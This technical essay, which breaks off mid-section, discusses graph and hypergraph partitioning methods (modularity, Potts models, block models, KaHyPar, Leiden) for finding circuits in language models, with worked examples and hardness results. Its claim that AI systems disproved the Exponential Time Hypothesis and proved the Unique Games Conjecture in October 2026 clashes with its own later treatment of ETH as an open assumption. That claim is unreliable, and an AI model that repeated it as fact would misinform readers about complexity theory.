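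Fortunato and Barthélemy derived this resolution limit for networks in general in *Resolution limit in community detection*. They describe a ring of 30 groups, each with five fully connected nodes and a single edge to each neighbouring group. Keeping the groups separate gives a modularity of 0.876, but joining them in pairs gives 0.888. More generally, maximising modularity can fail to separate groups with fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges, where L is the number of edges in the graph. For a billion unweighted edges, that threshold is about 22,400. The largest groups that Shilov and colleagues kept had 128 neurons, and would have only 8,128 internal edges even if fully connected. Maximising modularity could therefore merge two such groups even if only one edge connected them.

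Modularity also brings back a kind of balance, because it tends to find blocks with similar total degree (Peixoto, 2021, *Modularity maximization considered harmful*). It can also merge small communities while splitting a large one in the same network. A common remedy is to multiply the squared term by an adjustable resolution parameter. But *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) reports that in realistic test networks, often no value of this parameter recovers the built-in communities, because values that keep small ones apart also break up large ones.

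### Structure in random graphs

An algorithm that maximises modularity finds blocks even where there are none. Peixoto generated random networks of 1,000 nodes, each with five edges. Partitions chosen at random scored close to zero, but in one of the networks the partition with the highest modularity had 15 seemingly clear communities. The squared term gives the number of edges expected inside a block chosen without using the graph's edges, but the algorithm uses those edges to compare an enormous number of partitions and keeps the one with the highest score. In a random network, that score is high only by chance.

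The effect is large enough to matter in practice. Peixoto maximised modularity in 263 real networks, then did the same after randomly rewiring each one while preserving the nodes' degrees. The number of communities found in the rewired networks correlated strongly with the number found in the originals. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) reports that a real community structure can even have a lower modularity than the best partition of a random graph.

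So a high modularity is not evidence that a language model divides into circuits. One should at least compare the score with what the same procedure obtains on suitable random graphs, which *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* recommends for networks in general. Peixoto argues that other methods that score a partition without modelling how the network arose share these weaknesses to some degree, so cuts need the comparison too.

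### A null model for layers

The suitable random graph for comparison, called the null model, depends on the network. The usual null model for modularity preserves only the degrees. This is wrong for a transformer, because direct connections between neurons run only from earlier layers to later ones.

For example, a network might have three layers of 100 neurons, with each neuron in the first two layers connected to ten randomly chosen neurons in the next. Each middle-layer neuron then has ten outgoing connections and, on average, ten incoming ones. The usual null model gives two middle-layer neurons a 10% chance of being connected, although neurons in the same layer cannot connect. It gives a first-layer neuron and a middle-layer neuron a 5% chance, half the true rate.

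In a deep network, these errors can look like structure. For example, a network could have 30 equal layers with random connections from each layer to the next and no circuits. Cutting it into six blocks of five consecutive layers gives a modularity of 0.66, more than twice that of the natural split in the eight-node example. A transformer also has connections between distant layers, which would weaken this effect, but it would remain to the extent that neurons mostly influence nearby layers.

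Citation networks have the same problem, because papers cite only earlier papers. *Block-corrected Modularity for Community Detection* (2025) warns that publication dates alone can create groups that an algorithm mistakes for real communities. One alternative null model preserves the number of incoming and outgoing edges at each node, but still allows edges backwards in time. *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs* (2015) proposes a null model that also accounts for how many edges pass from layer to layer.

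For a transformer, one could preserve the total connection weight between every pair of layers. If W is the total weight from the layer of neuron i to the layer of neuron j, s_i the part that i sends and r_j the part that j receives, the expected weight between them is

P_ij = s_i r_j / W.

With W = 1,000, s_i = 10 and r_j = 20, the weight expected by chance is 0.2, and only weight above this favours putting the two neurons together. Any partition into whole layers then scores exactly zero, because the expected total weight between two layers equals the actual total. The layers therefore can't explain the blocks, but searching through many partitions still introduces bias, so one would still have to compare the result with rewired graphs.

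### The Constant Potts Model

The Constant Potts Model drops the null model and charges a fixed price γ for every pair of nodes in the same block:

score = Σ_s [ e_s − γ n_s (n_s − 1) / 2 ],

where e_s is the total edge weight inside block s and n_s its number of nodes. In the example, the natural split has 13 internal edges and 10 + 3 = 13 pairs, so it scores 13 − 13γ. A single block scores 14 − 28γ. The natural split is therefore better only when γ exceeds 1/15. This is also the density of edges between the two groups, since they have 15 pairs between them and one edge. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, who introduced the model, show that this holds in general: splitting a block in two improves the score when the density of connections between the two parts is below γ.

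The natural split remains the best partition until γ reaches 1, when putting each node in its own block scores equally well. Adding 60 edges elsewhere makes no difference, because the formula for a block's score doesn't include the rest of the network. Traag and colleagues therefore call the model resolution-limit-free, meaning that any selection of blocks from the best partition is also the best partition of the subgraph they form. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) objects that this definition doesn't fully deal with the original problem. If γ is too low, the model still merges groups that are plainly separate. In the ring of five-node groups, neighbouring groups merge when γ is below 1/25.

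There may also be no single γ that suits every circuit. Suppose one circuit is loose, with a density of 0.02 between its two halves, while two tighter circuits have a density of 0.05 between them. γ must be below 0.02 to keep the loose circuit whole, but above 0.05 to keep the other two apart. *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* (Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues) reaches a similar conclusion about a related model, that one global criterion doesn't seem able to find all communities when their sizes vary widely.

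Traag and colleagues got excellent results on artificial networks, but they calculated γ from the communities they had built into those networks and did not settle how to choose it when the communities are unknown. Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden with six values of γ, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the groups because no single value suited every mechanism. These values are large because the edge weights are z-scores, which also serve as a null model.

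### Statistical block models

A stochastic block model treats the partition as an explanation of the graph. It assumes that the probability p of an edge between two nodes depends only on their blocks, and the probability of the whole graph is then

Π_{i<j} p^(A_ij) (1 − p)^(1 − A_ij),

where A_ij is 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise, and p is the value for their two blocks. For the natural split, the best values are 1 inside each block and 1/15 between them, which gives the example graph a probability of 0.025. With a single block, p is 1/2 and the probability is one in 268 million.

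But if each of the eight nodes has its own block, every pair can have its own p, set to 1 if the pair is connected and 0 if it isn't, and the graph has probability 1. The plain likelihood therefore also has a trivial optimum, at the opposite extreme from the cut's. *On community structure in complex networks* (2019) notes that people who fit block models this way usually have to select the number of blocks.

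The alternative is to average over all possible values of p instead of choosing the best ones. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the natural split gives the example graph a probability of about one in 10,600. The best 4/4 split gives one in 23 million, eight separate nodes one in 268 million, and a single block one in 1.2 billion. Models with many blocks give the graph a lower probability because they spread their probability over many different graphs. According to *20 years of network community detection* (Fortunato and Newman, 2022), an advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require knowing the number of blocks in advance. It also protects against finding structure in noise. In a network that Peixoto built with 30 communities, maximising modularity found 18 and a block model found all 30. But Fortunato and Newman note that block models can have resolution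 limits too. They also describe a threshold below which communities exist but are too faint for any algorithm to find.

Unlike the other objectives, block models group nodes that connect to the rest of the graph in the same way, whether or not they connect to one another. In the Dallas example, this could put the neurons for Texas and those for saying "Austin" in separate blocks. A block can even be internally disconnected, a problem that *Using Stochastic Block Models for Community Detection* (2025) examines in real networks. In a transformer, neurons in the same layer have the same possible senders and readers, so a partition into layers might explain the graph best.

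Plain block models also ignore differences in degree, which can badly distort the results when some nodes have far more edges than others. Karrer and Newman (2010) corrected for this in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks* and got much better results on real and artificial networks. The correction would matter here, since Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that were among the most important in their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts. *Community detection in networks* (2016) shows that maximising modularity is a special case of fitting a block model by maximum likelihood. This helps explain modularity but doesn't fix its faults.

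### Which objective supports a causal claim?

To call a block a circuit is to make a claim about what would happen under ablation. Whether an objective supports such a claim depends on what the edges measure. If they measure direct influence, a small cut has a fairly clear meaning. The attribution A_ij(x) estimates how much the activation of j would change if i were set to zero. Adding this up over every unit i outside a block B and every unit j inside it gives

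Σ_{j in B} | Σ_{i not in B} A_ij(x) | ≤ Σ_{j in B} Σ_{i not in B} | A_ij(x) |.

The left side estimates how much ablating everything outside the block would directly disturb it. The right side is the incoming part of the cut on prompt x. So if little weight enters a block, its units should behave much the same without the rest of the model. This relies on the linear estimate, which may fail when thousands of units change at once. The influence can also be large on a few prompts even when the average over many is small.

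A small cut also doesn't show that a block is important. A neuron that never activates influences nothing, so separating it adds nothing to the cut. To tell whether a block matters, we need its attribution to the model's output as well. We also need to compare the size of the cut with the block's other connections, which is an argument for the normalised cut. An incoming weight of 1 is negligible for a block with an internal weight of 100, but large for one with an internal weight of 0.1.

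A dense block supports a weaker claim. Ten neurons in Llama-3.1-8B might all have edges to one another, 45 in total, while each has edges to only one in a thousand of the other neurons. Partitioning with the Constant Potts Model would readily put the ten in one block. But because there are so many other neurons, about 4,600 edges would leave the block, which is 99% of all its connections. The ten neurons are densely connected to one another, but they may depend on the rest of Llama for nearly everything they do.

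In a co-occurrence graph, a small cut means that units in different blocks are seldom important on the same prompts. In a similarity graph, it means that they have different roles. Neither directly measures how much the blocks influence each other. Shilov and colleagues therefore used Leiden only to propose groups, and tested each group by ablation. In *ADAG*, where the edges measure similarity of role, Arora and colleagues ablated the groups behind the answer "Austin" one at a time. Most of these ablations had little effect on the top predictions, but ablating the group for the first token of capital cities changed the answer to "Texas".

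For a graph of direct influence, the normalised cut therefore best matches the definition of a circuit. Standard hypergraph partitioners instead minimise the cut-net or connectivity metric under a balance constraint. One could still run them with a large ε and many different numbers of blocks, then discard the blocks with a high share of their connection weight crossing the boundary. The balance constraint would then only rule out the trivial answer, and the remaining blocks could come from partitions of very different sizes.

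## How does a multilevel partitioner work?

Today's partitioners grew out of a simple procedure for improving an existing partition. *An Efficient Heuristic Procedure for Partitioning Graphs* (Kernighan and Lin, 1970) gives the example of placing the components of an electronic circuit on printed circuit cards, where each card holds a limited number of components and connections between cards are expensive. The procedure starts with two blocks and swaps nodes between them to reduce the cut. *A Linear-Time Heuristic for Improving Network Partitions* (Fiduccia and Mattheyses, 1982) moves single nodes instead of pairs and tracks the effects efficiently, so the time for one pass grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

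On a large graph, such a procedure easily gets stuck at a partition that no short series of moves can improve. The multilevel scheme reduces this problem by moving large groups of nodes first and single nodes last. *A Fast and High Quality Multilevel Scheme for Partitioning Irregular Graphs* (Karypis and Kumar, 1998) describes METIS, a program for ordinary graphs. *Multilevel Hypergraph Partitioning* (Karypis, Aggarwal and colleagues, 1999) extended the scheme to the hypergraphs used in chip design, which led to the program hMETIS. According to a later overview with the same title (Karypis, 2002), researchers first developed multilevel methods for scientific computing, and chip designers quickly saw their advantages. The leading current programs are KaHyPar, described in *High-Quality Hypergraph Partitioning* (Schlag, Heuer and colleagues, 2021), and its parallel successor Mt-KaHyPar, described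 in *Scalable High-Quality Hypergraph Partitioning* (Gottesbüren, Heuer and colleagues, 2023).

All of these programs work in three stages. Coarsening merges nodes step by step until the graph is small. Initial partitioning divides the small graph into blocks. Uncoarsening then undoes the merges in reverse order and improves the partition after each step.

### Coarsening

Karypis and Kumar prefer to shrink a graph by heavy-edge matching. The program visits the nodes in random order and pairs each unpaired node with the unpaired neighbour connected to it by the heaviest edge. Each pair becomes one node of the smaller graph, with the combined weight of the two. If both had an edge to the same third node, those edges become one edge with their combined weight.

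In the eight-node example, a to e form one group, f to h form another, and a single edge joins e to f. All edges have weight 1, so the partitioner pairs nodes at random. Suppose it pairs a with b, c with d, and g with h. It then pairs e with f, the only neighbour of e still unpaired. The smaller graph has four nodes of weight 2: ab, cd, ef and gh. The edge between ab and cd has weight 4, and ef has an edge of weight 2 to each of the other three nodes. The total edge weight has fallen from 14 to 10 because four edges now lie inside merged nodes, where no partition of the smaller graph can cut them. Choosing heavy edges puts as much weight as possible inside merged nodes.

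Any partition of the smaller graph is also a partition of the original with the same cut, but the reverse is not true. Since e and f have merged, the natural split between them is no longer available. The best split of the smaller graph into equal halves puts ab and cd on one side and ef and gh on the other, with a cut of 4.

Clustering makes such mistakes less likely because a node can also join neighbours that have already merged. After a and b merge, e has an edge of weight 2 to the pair and an edge of weight 1 to f, so it joins a and b. Mt-KaHyPar uses a method of this kind, in which each node joins the cluster with the highest rating. In label propagation, a related method, every node starts with its own label and repeatedly takes the label with the most weight among its neighbours. Nodes with the same label then merge.

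In a hypergraph, two nodes can share several hyperedges of different sizes. KaHyPar and Mt-KaHyPar rate a pair u and v by

r(u, v) = Σ w_e / (|e| − 1),

where the sum runs over all hyperedges e that contain both nodes, w_e is the weight of the hyperedge and |e| the number of nodes in it. A shared hyperedge of two nodes adds its full weight, while one of 101 nodes adds only a hundredth of it.

This rule can merge the wrong nodes on a hyperDAG, in which each hyperedge contains a unit and all its readers. In the eight-node example, where signals run from earlier letters to later ones, the hyperedge of e is {e, f} and that of f is {f, g, h}. So f has a rating of 1 with e, but only 1/2 with g or h. If the program visits f first, it merges f with e, although f belongs with g and h. In general, a unit with a single reader gets a high rating with that reader, even if their connection is the only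 one between two circuits.

Coarsening could also produce a few very heavy nodes, which would make it hard to form balanced blocks. For k blocks, KaHyPar therefore limits each merged node to about 1/(160 × k) of the total weight, and it stops coarsening when fewer than 160 × k nodes remain. For example, dividing the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B into 128 blocks would give a smallest graph of about 20,480 nodes, each with at most 23 neurons. Coarsening also ends when no permitted merge remains. Mt-KaHyPar also stops if a round removes 1% of the nodes or fewer, and it never shrinks the graph by more than a factor of 2.5 in one round, so that successive levels stay similar enough for refinement to work well.

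KaHyPar merges only two nodes at a time, so a graph of n nodes has nearly n levels, and each merge takes account of all those before it. The extra levels give more opportunities to correct the partition later but lengthen the running time. Henne, Meyerhenke and colleagues (2015), in *n-Level Hypergraph Partitioning*, tried an early version that also divided the rating by the product of the two nodes' weights, so that light nodes would merge before heavy ones.

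Ratings depend only on a node's immediate surroundings. To account for the graph's wider structure, KaHyPar first looks for communities with the Louvain algorithm, which maximises modularity, and then merges only nodes from the same community. Schlag and colleagues found that this substantially improved the final partitions. For a language model, restricting merges in this way would bring back some of the weaknesses of modularity. If Louvain puts two circuits in one community, their units may still merge, and if it splits a large circuit, the parts cannot merge during coarsening.

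### Initial partitioning

Dividing the smallest graph sets the rough outline of the final partition, and the graph is small enough that the program can try many divisions. One simple method starts from a single node and grows a block around it, adding neighbours in the order the program reaches them, until the block contains half the total weight.

The result depends on the starting node and on which neighbours happen to be added. In the small graph above, a block that starts at ef can grow to any of its three neighbours. Adding gh gives a cut of 4, whereas adding ab or cd gives 8. A greedy version adds the neighbour that leaves the smallest cut, which here is gh. Karypis and Kumar found that the greedy version depends less on the starting node, so they ran it from only four random nodes, compared with ten for the simple version.

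KaHyPar tries nine methods for each two-way split. Six are variants of greedy growth, and the others are random assignment, breadth-first growth and label propagation. It runs each method 20 times with different random choices, improves every result by moving single nodes, and keeps the best of the 180 results. Schlag and colleagues report that this mixture gives better partitions than any single method. Mt-KaHyPar saves time by dropping a method after five runs if its average result is at least two standard deviations worse than the best partition so far.

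### Moving one node at a time

Uncoarsening starts by splitting the merged nodes of the smallest graph into the nodes they came from. Each of these nodes begins in its merged node's block, so the split doesn't change the cut. The program can then move them separately, which often allows a better partition.

Fiduccia and Mattheyses choose the moves by their gain, the amount by which a move would reduce the cut. In an ordinary graph,

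gain(v) = Σ w_vu, over neighbours u in the other block, − Σ w_vu, over neighbours u in the same block.

The example now has the blocks {a, b, c, d} and {e, f, g, h}, with a cut of 4. Node e has four edges to the other block and one edge, to f, inside its own, so its gain is 4 − 1 = 3. The gain is 1 − 3 = −2 for a, b, c and d, −3 for f, and −2 for g and h. Moving e reduces the cut from 4 to 1 and produces the natural split, which corrects the mistake of merging e with f. As before, the balance constraint allows this move only if ε is at least 0.25.

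After the move, the program locks e in its new block for the rest of the pass and updates the gains of its neighbours. It then makes the best move still allowed, even if that move increases the cut. With ε = 0.25, no block may have more than five nodes, so the next node has to come from the larger block. The best candidates are a, b, c and d, all with a gain of −4. If ties go to the earlier letter, the pass moves e, a, f, b, c, g, d and h, in that order, and the cut after each move is 1, 5, 6, 8, 8, 8, 6 and 4. By the end every node has changed sides, so the partition is the original one with the two blocks exchanged. The program then returns to the best partition of the pass, the one after the first move, and starts another pass with all nodes unlocked. It stops when a pass brings no improvement. On four sample chips, Fiduccia and Mattheyses' program needed between two and five passes.

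The bad moves achieved nothing here, but in other cases they are essential. Suppose x and y are in the same block, joined by an edge of weight 5, and each has edges of total weight 3 to the other block and no others. Moving x alone has a gain of 3 − 5 = −2. Once x has moved, moving y has a gain of 3 + 5 = 8, so the two moves together reduce the cut by 6. A program that made only moves with a positive gain would make neither move. The example also explains much of the benefit of coarsening. Heavy-edge matching would probably merge x and y, and a single move on the coarser level would then take both to the other block, with a gain of 6.

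Accepting moves that worsen the cut helps only up to a point, because moving a group of a hundred nodes one at a time would take a very long series of worsening moves before the cut improved. At a coarse level, the same group may be a single node. The partitioner can therefore place large groups while the graph is small and refine their boundaries later.

The Fiduccia-Mattheyses algorithm keeps a list of nodes for every possible gain so that it can find the best move quickly. The gains must be whole numbers from a limited range, which they are when the program counts connections but not when it adds up attribution scores. One could round the scores to whole numbers or, as KaHyPar does, keep the moves in a priority queue, a data structure that returns the largest entry.

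Later programs rarely move every node in a pass. Karypis and Kumar's program ends a pass after 50 moves that don't reduce the cut, and it can start with only the nodes that have edges across the boundary. In their tests, a pass usually moved fewer than 5% of the nodes. KaHyPar starts each search at the two nodes it has just separated and expands to their neighbours. It stops when the recent gains make further improvement unlikely. If μ is the average gain since the last improvement and σ² is the variance of those gains, the search stops after about σ² / (4μ²) moves. With an average gain of −0.5 and a variance of 40, that is about 40 moves.

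### Large hyperedges and flows

Moving single nodes works less well when hyperedges are large. With two blocks and hyperedges of weight 1, a node's gain is the number of its hyperedges in which it is the only node on its side, minus the number that lie entirely on its side. A hyperedge with at least two nodes on each side contributes nothing to the gain of any of its nodes.

Suppose a unit sends a signal to nine readers, and these ten nodes are split evenly between two blocks. To remove the hyperedge from the cut, the program has to move all five nodes from one block to the other. The hyperedge stays cut until the fifth move, so the first four moves have zero gain for this hyperedge. If most hyperedges are like this, most gains are zero, and the program can't tell which node to move next. In the filtered hyperDAG of a language model, a unit could easily have hundreds of readers.

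Heuer, Sanders and Schlag (2018), in *Network Flow-Based Refinement for Multilevel Hypergraph Partitioning*, deal with this by computing the best position for the boundary in a whole region at once. Finding the smallest balanced cut is NP-hard, but fast algorithms can find the smallest cut that separates two given nodes. They treat each edge as a pipe whose capacity is its weight and compute the largest possible flow from one node to the other. This flow equals the weight of the smallest cut between them, and the saturated pipes show where to cut.

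KaHyPar takes two neighbouring blocks and selects a region on both sides of their boundary. It merges everything outside the region into a source in one block and a sink in the other, so only nodes in the region can change blocks. Each hyperedge becomes a single edge with capacity equal to its weight, and edges of unlimited capacity connect it to its nodes. Cutting a hyperedge therefore adds its weight to the total only once, however many of its nodes lie on each side. In the example with ten nodes, the algorithm compares whole partitions of the region, so each individual move doesn't have to improve the cut.

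The smallest cut may violate the balance constraint. In the eight-node graph, with a as the source and h as the sink, only one unit of flow can get through, because the edge from e to f is the only connection between the groups. Cutting that edge gives blocks of five and three. If ε is 0, KaHyPar turns f, g and h into sinks, along with one more node next to the cut, in this case e. The largest flow is now 4, which gives the 4/4 split with a cut of 4. KaHyPar keeps enlarging the smaller side in this way until the partition is balanced or the cut exceeds the one it started with.

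Flows take much longer than single moves, so Mt-KaHyPar tries the fastest method first at each level. Label propagation makes all the simple moves with a positive gain, Fiduccia–Mattheyses searches try short series of moves that include some with a negative gain, and flows finally look for larger rearrangements.

### From two blocks to thousands

A program can produce more than two blocks by recursive bisection, which splits the graph in two and then keeps splitting each part in two. This takes 14 rounds for 10,000 blocks. Direct k-way partitioning instead creates all the blocks on the smallest graph and then moves nodes between any of them during uncoarsening.

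With recursive bisection, an early mistake is permanent. If the first division puts half of a circuit on each side, no later division can reunite it. The balance constraint also becomes stricter, because the deviations from equal size can multiply over the rounds. To guarantee a final limit of ε, KaHyPar allows the first division a deviation of only

ε′ = (1 + ε)^(1/⌈log₂ k⌉) − 1.

For 10,000 blocks and ε = 0.03, the allowed imbalance in the first division is 0.2%. Even with ε = 10, it is only 19%, so neither side could contain more than about 59% of the neurons. A large ε therefore gives the early divisions much less freedom than it appears to, although KaHyPar adjusts the limit for later divisions based on the sizes it has obtained so far.

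When optimising the connectivity metric, recursive bisection has to keep track of hyperedges it has already cut, since further divisions can spread them over more blocks. KaHyPar does this by splitting each cut hyperedge into two smaller ones, one for each side. Under the cut-net metric it can drop cut hyperedges, because dividing them further doesn't increase the metric.

Direct partitioning can correct a circuit that lies across several blocks, but each node has many possible destinations. An early algorithm kept a separate queue for every ordered pair of blocks, or almost 100 million queues for 10,000 blocks. Henne and colleagues give this as one reason earlier k-way programs for hypergraphs made only greedy moves. Their program uses one queue per block and considers moving a node only to blocks with which it already shares a hyperedge. Recursive bisection long gave better results on hypergraphs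 than direct partitioning, and Schlag and colleagues describe KaHyPar's direct method as the first to outperform it significantly.

That advantage may not carry over to a map with thousands of small circuits. Schlag and colleagues tested KaHyPar with at most 128 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, its usual setting of 160 nodes per block would end coarsening at 1.6 million nodes, several times more than Llama-3.1-8B has MLP neurons, and the weight limit would prevent any two neurons from merging. The same would happen with more than about 2,900 blocks. KaHyPar would then have to do most of the partitioning by recursive bisection, the method it uses to create the initial blocks. One could lower the setting to 10 nodes per block, but merged nodes could still contain no more than five neurons.

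Recursive bisection has one advantage when the number of circuits is unknown. Schlag and colleagues point out that it can work from a maximum block size instead of a fixed number of blocks, and stop dividing a block once it is small enough. For circuits, one could also stop when any further division of a block would cut too much of its internal weight.

### How Leiden differs

Leiden, a revision of Louvain that Shilov and colleagues used to find groups of neurons, also alternates between moving and merging nodes. It starts with every node in its own block and moves nodes one by one to whichever neighbouring block improves the objective most. When no move helps, it merges nodes within blocks and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

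The eight-node example takes only one round under the Constant Potts Model with γ = 0.5. Moving a node into a block adds 1 to the score for each edge between the node and the block, and subtracts 0.5 for each node already in the block. If the algorithm visits the nodes in alphabetical order, a joins b for a gain of 0.5, c joins them for 2 − 1 = 1, and d joins for 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Node e joins these four for 4 − 2 = 2, since joining f would gain only 0.5. Adding f to the block of five would change the score by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so f joins g instead, and h then joins them. Merging the two blocks would lower the score by 6.5, so the algorithm stops at the natural split, with a through e in one block and f through h in the other.

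Leiden has no balance constraint, and the graph and γ determine the number of blocks, so nobody had to choose two blocks or allow an imbalance of 25%. This suits circuit discovery, where the number of circuits is unknown and their sizes differ. A chip-design partitioner instead coarsens the graph only to prepare it for division into a fixed number of blocks, and it guides the coarsening with ratings other than the objective itself.

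Leiden also has a safeguard against poor merges. Louvain turns each block into a single node, which can lock in a mistake and even leave a block whose parts aren't connected to one another. Leiden first looks for well-connected parts within each block, then turns each part, rather than the whole block, into a node. These parts start the next round in the same block, but the algorithm can still separate them. Unlike KaHyPar, Leiden doesn't undo its merges level by level, so a unit in the wrong part stays there until the next full run, which starts again from single nodes but keeps the blocks found so far.

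### Where coarsening could fail on a language model

Refinement can make up for a lot of careless merging. Karypis and Kumar compared heavy-edge matching with three other schemes, including random matching and one that prefers light edges. On most of their graphs, the four schemes produced final 32-block cuts within 5% of one another. But many of these graphs were engineering meshes, in which most nodes have similar numbers of neighbours, whereas a language model has hubs, such as the few neurons that Shilov and colleagues found important on a large share of prompts.

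Hubs can halt coarsening. If 1,000 units are connected only to one hub, matching can pair the hub with just one of them, so 1,001 nodes become 1,000. Clustering does better, but under the 23-neuron limit from the 128-block example, only 22 units could join the hub, and the other 978 would have no permitted partner. Real units have other connections too, but the weaker these are, the more the hub determines which units merge.

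To save time, KaHyPar leaves hyperedges of more than 1,000 nodes out of its ratings. In a hyperDAG of Llama that includes every possible reader, each neuron outside the last layer has at least 14,336 readers, so KaHyPar would ignore its hyperedge, and no neuron would have a partner to merge with. After filtering, the rule might be useful, because it would stop the hyperedges of hubs from drawing unrelated units together.

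KaHyPar has another shortcut for hypergraphs in which at least half of the hyperedges have 28 or more nodes. Before the main coarsening stage, it merges nodes that belong to nearly the same hyperedges. It measures their similarity as the number of hyperedges they share, divided by the number that contain at least one of them. Suppose two neurons belong to 20 hyperedges each and share 15, all from hubs that most neurons read. Their similarity is 15/25 = 0.6, although they have nothing else in common. Turning this step off would be safer, as would removing the hubs beforehand and assigning them to blocks at the end.

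Dense connections make the smallest graph less informative. If each neuron in Llama has 100 connections, it is linked to about 0.02% of the others. A merged node of 23 neurons has up to 2,300 connections, and if these are spread without regard to the groups, they lead to about a tenth of the roughly 20,000 nodes in the smallest graph. Most of these edges have similar, low weights, so the initial partitioning methods can't easily tell good cuts from bad ones. Merges that follow the circuits concentrate the connections on fewer, heavier edges, so the quality of the first merges matters most in a dense graph.

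Units with several roles could cause the most serious errors. Suppose a unit s belongs to two circuits and has an edge of weight 5 to x in one and an edge of weight 4 to y in the other. Heavy-edge clustering may first merge s with x. If y's other edges all weigh 3 or less, y then joins them, and a single node contains both x and y, which come from different circuits and have no direct connection. More units may follow y in the same way.

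During uncoarsening, y can move out again if the rest of its circuit is in another block. With three edges of weight 3 to that block, its gain would be 9 − 4 = 5. But if the rest of the circuit is in the same block as y, those three edges are internal, and moving y alone would increase the cut. Separating the two circuits would then take a long series of bad moves, since a flow computation between two blocks can't help while both circuits are in the same block.

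KaHyPar can run the multilevel scheme again on a finished partition, merging only nodes that are already in the same block. This preserves the existing partition on the smallest graph, and if refinement starts from it, the cut cannot get worse. Because KaHyPar visits nodes in random order, the new run may merge different nodes, which may allow moves that were impossible before. The new run can separate two circuits in the same block only if moving one of them to another block reduces the cut and keeps every block within its size limit.

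## Does the hardness of partitioning rule the approach out?

The refinement methods in KaHyPar and Leiden can stop at a partition far from the best one. No known method always avoids this in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph. Complexity theorists have shown that, under various assumptions, no such method exists. In October 2026, AI systems disproved one of the usual assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and proved another, the Unique Games Conjecture.

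### What follows from P ≠ NP

Some hardness results assume only that P ≠ NP. Finding the smallest balanced cut is NP-hard for both graphs and hypergraphs, even with two blocks, for any ε small enough that one block can't hold every node. Papp and colleagues proved that this is also true for hyperDAGs, so the special structure of hypergraphs that come from computations doesn't remove the hardness.

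Even a rough approximation is NP-hard when there are many blocks of exactly equal size. Andreev and Räcke proved this by translating a packing problem into a graph. The packing problem is to decide whether a list of numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums. For example, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7 form two groups that each add up to 18. The proof replaces each number with a separate cluster of that many nodes, with every pair of nodes in a cluster connected. In the example, the graph must then be divided into two blocks of exactly 18 nodes. The best partition cuts no edges if the packing problem has a solution; otherwise, every partition splits at least one cluster. An algorithm that guaranteed a cut of at most a million times the minimum would have to find a cut of zero whenever one exists, so it would solve the packing problem, which is NP-hard when the number of groups can grow.

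On a dense hyperDAG, the smallest cut splits the model by layer order. Requiring every block to contain an equal share of every layer would prevent this, but it creates a similar obstacle. Papp and colleagues proved that it is then NP-hard to tell whether the best partition cuts nothing or about n^(1−δ) hyperedges, for any δ > 0, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation factor unless P = NP. Their proof is a reduction from the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that no two neighbours match. With two blocks and a fixed number of constraints, they can reduce the partitioning problem to an ordinary split in half, which gives some guarantee, although a much weaker one. Each layer adds a constraint, and Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so it is unclear how much the hardness result applies to it.

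In both proofs, the natural groups are separate pieces of the graph that a simple search would find at once. The hard part is packing them into blocks of the required sizes, which someone looking for circuits doesn't need to do. The proofs therefore give no reason to expect circuits to be hard to find, though they are a reason to keep the balance constraint loose.

But some objectives are hard even without the balance constraint. Brandes and colleagues proved in 2008 that maximising modularity is NP-hard. Dinh, Li and Thai later proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum modularity unless P = NP.

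### What fast algorithms can guarantee

Papp and colleagues report that the best known approximation factors for an exact split into halves are at most a constant times log n for graphs and roughly √n for hypergraphs. If n is the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, log₂ n is about 19 and √n is about 677, before any constants. If the best split cuts 1% of the hyperedges, an algorithm with a factor of 677 could cut all of them and still meet its guarantee.

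The same factors apply when the two blocks may differ in size, because one can add εn unconnected nodes and split the larger graph exactly in half. In the eight-node example, where a to e form one group and f to h the other, ε = 0.25 adds two nodes. Placing both with f to h turns the natural 5/3 split into a 5/5 split with the same cut of 1.

Many other algorithms may return blocks of unequal size, but their guarantees compare the cut with that of the best exactly equal split. Suppose two fully connected groups have 600 and 400 nodes, with a single edge between them. With ε = 0.2, the best partition cuts one edge. The best equal split has to separate 100 nodes from the larger group, which cuts 50,000 edges. An algorithm guaranteed to cut at most twice as many edges as the best equal split could cut 100,000 edges and still meet its guarantee.

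Recursive bisection can do just as badly even when every split is the best possible. Papp and colleagues give an example that, with 1,200 nodes, has three dense groups of 200 and six of 100, to be divided into four blocks of 300. The best first split puts the three large groups on one side and the six small ones on the other, and cuts nothing. Dividing the three large groups into two blocks of 300 then requires cutting through at least one of them. A direct method can combine each large group with a small one and put the last three small groups together, which cuts only a few hyperedges. The ratio of the recursive cut to the direct one grows in proportion to n.

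Finding an exact answer is feasible only if the cut is tiny. If the best partition cuts at most L hyperedges, we can find it by trying every set of L hyperedges, removing them, and checking whether the remaining pieces fit into the blocks. With one hyperedge for each neuron in Llama and L = 3, there are already about 16 quadrillion sets to try. Papp and colleagues also give strong evidence that the exponent in the running time has to grow with L. They prove that the problem is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows how to avoid this growth.

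A more useful guarantee exists for objectives that compare a cut with the size of the blocks, such as conductance, which is the cut divided by the smaller block's total connections. If the best two-way split of an ordinary graph has conductance φ, a classical method based on one eigenvector finds a split with conductance at most 2√φ. This guarantee is strong only when the graph separates very clearly. For φ = 0.0001 the limit is 0.02, which is still a very clean split, but for φ = 0.1 it is 0.63, which would be a poor one.

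### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Better hypergraph algorithms might be able to close the gap between log n for graphs and √n for hypergraphs. Papp and colleagues addressed this possibility with a result that assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0.

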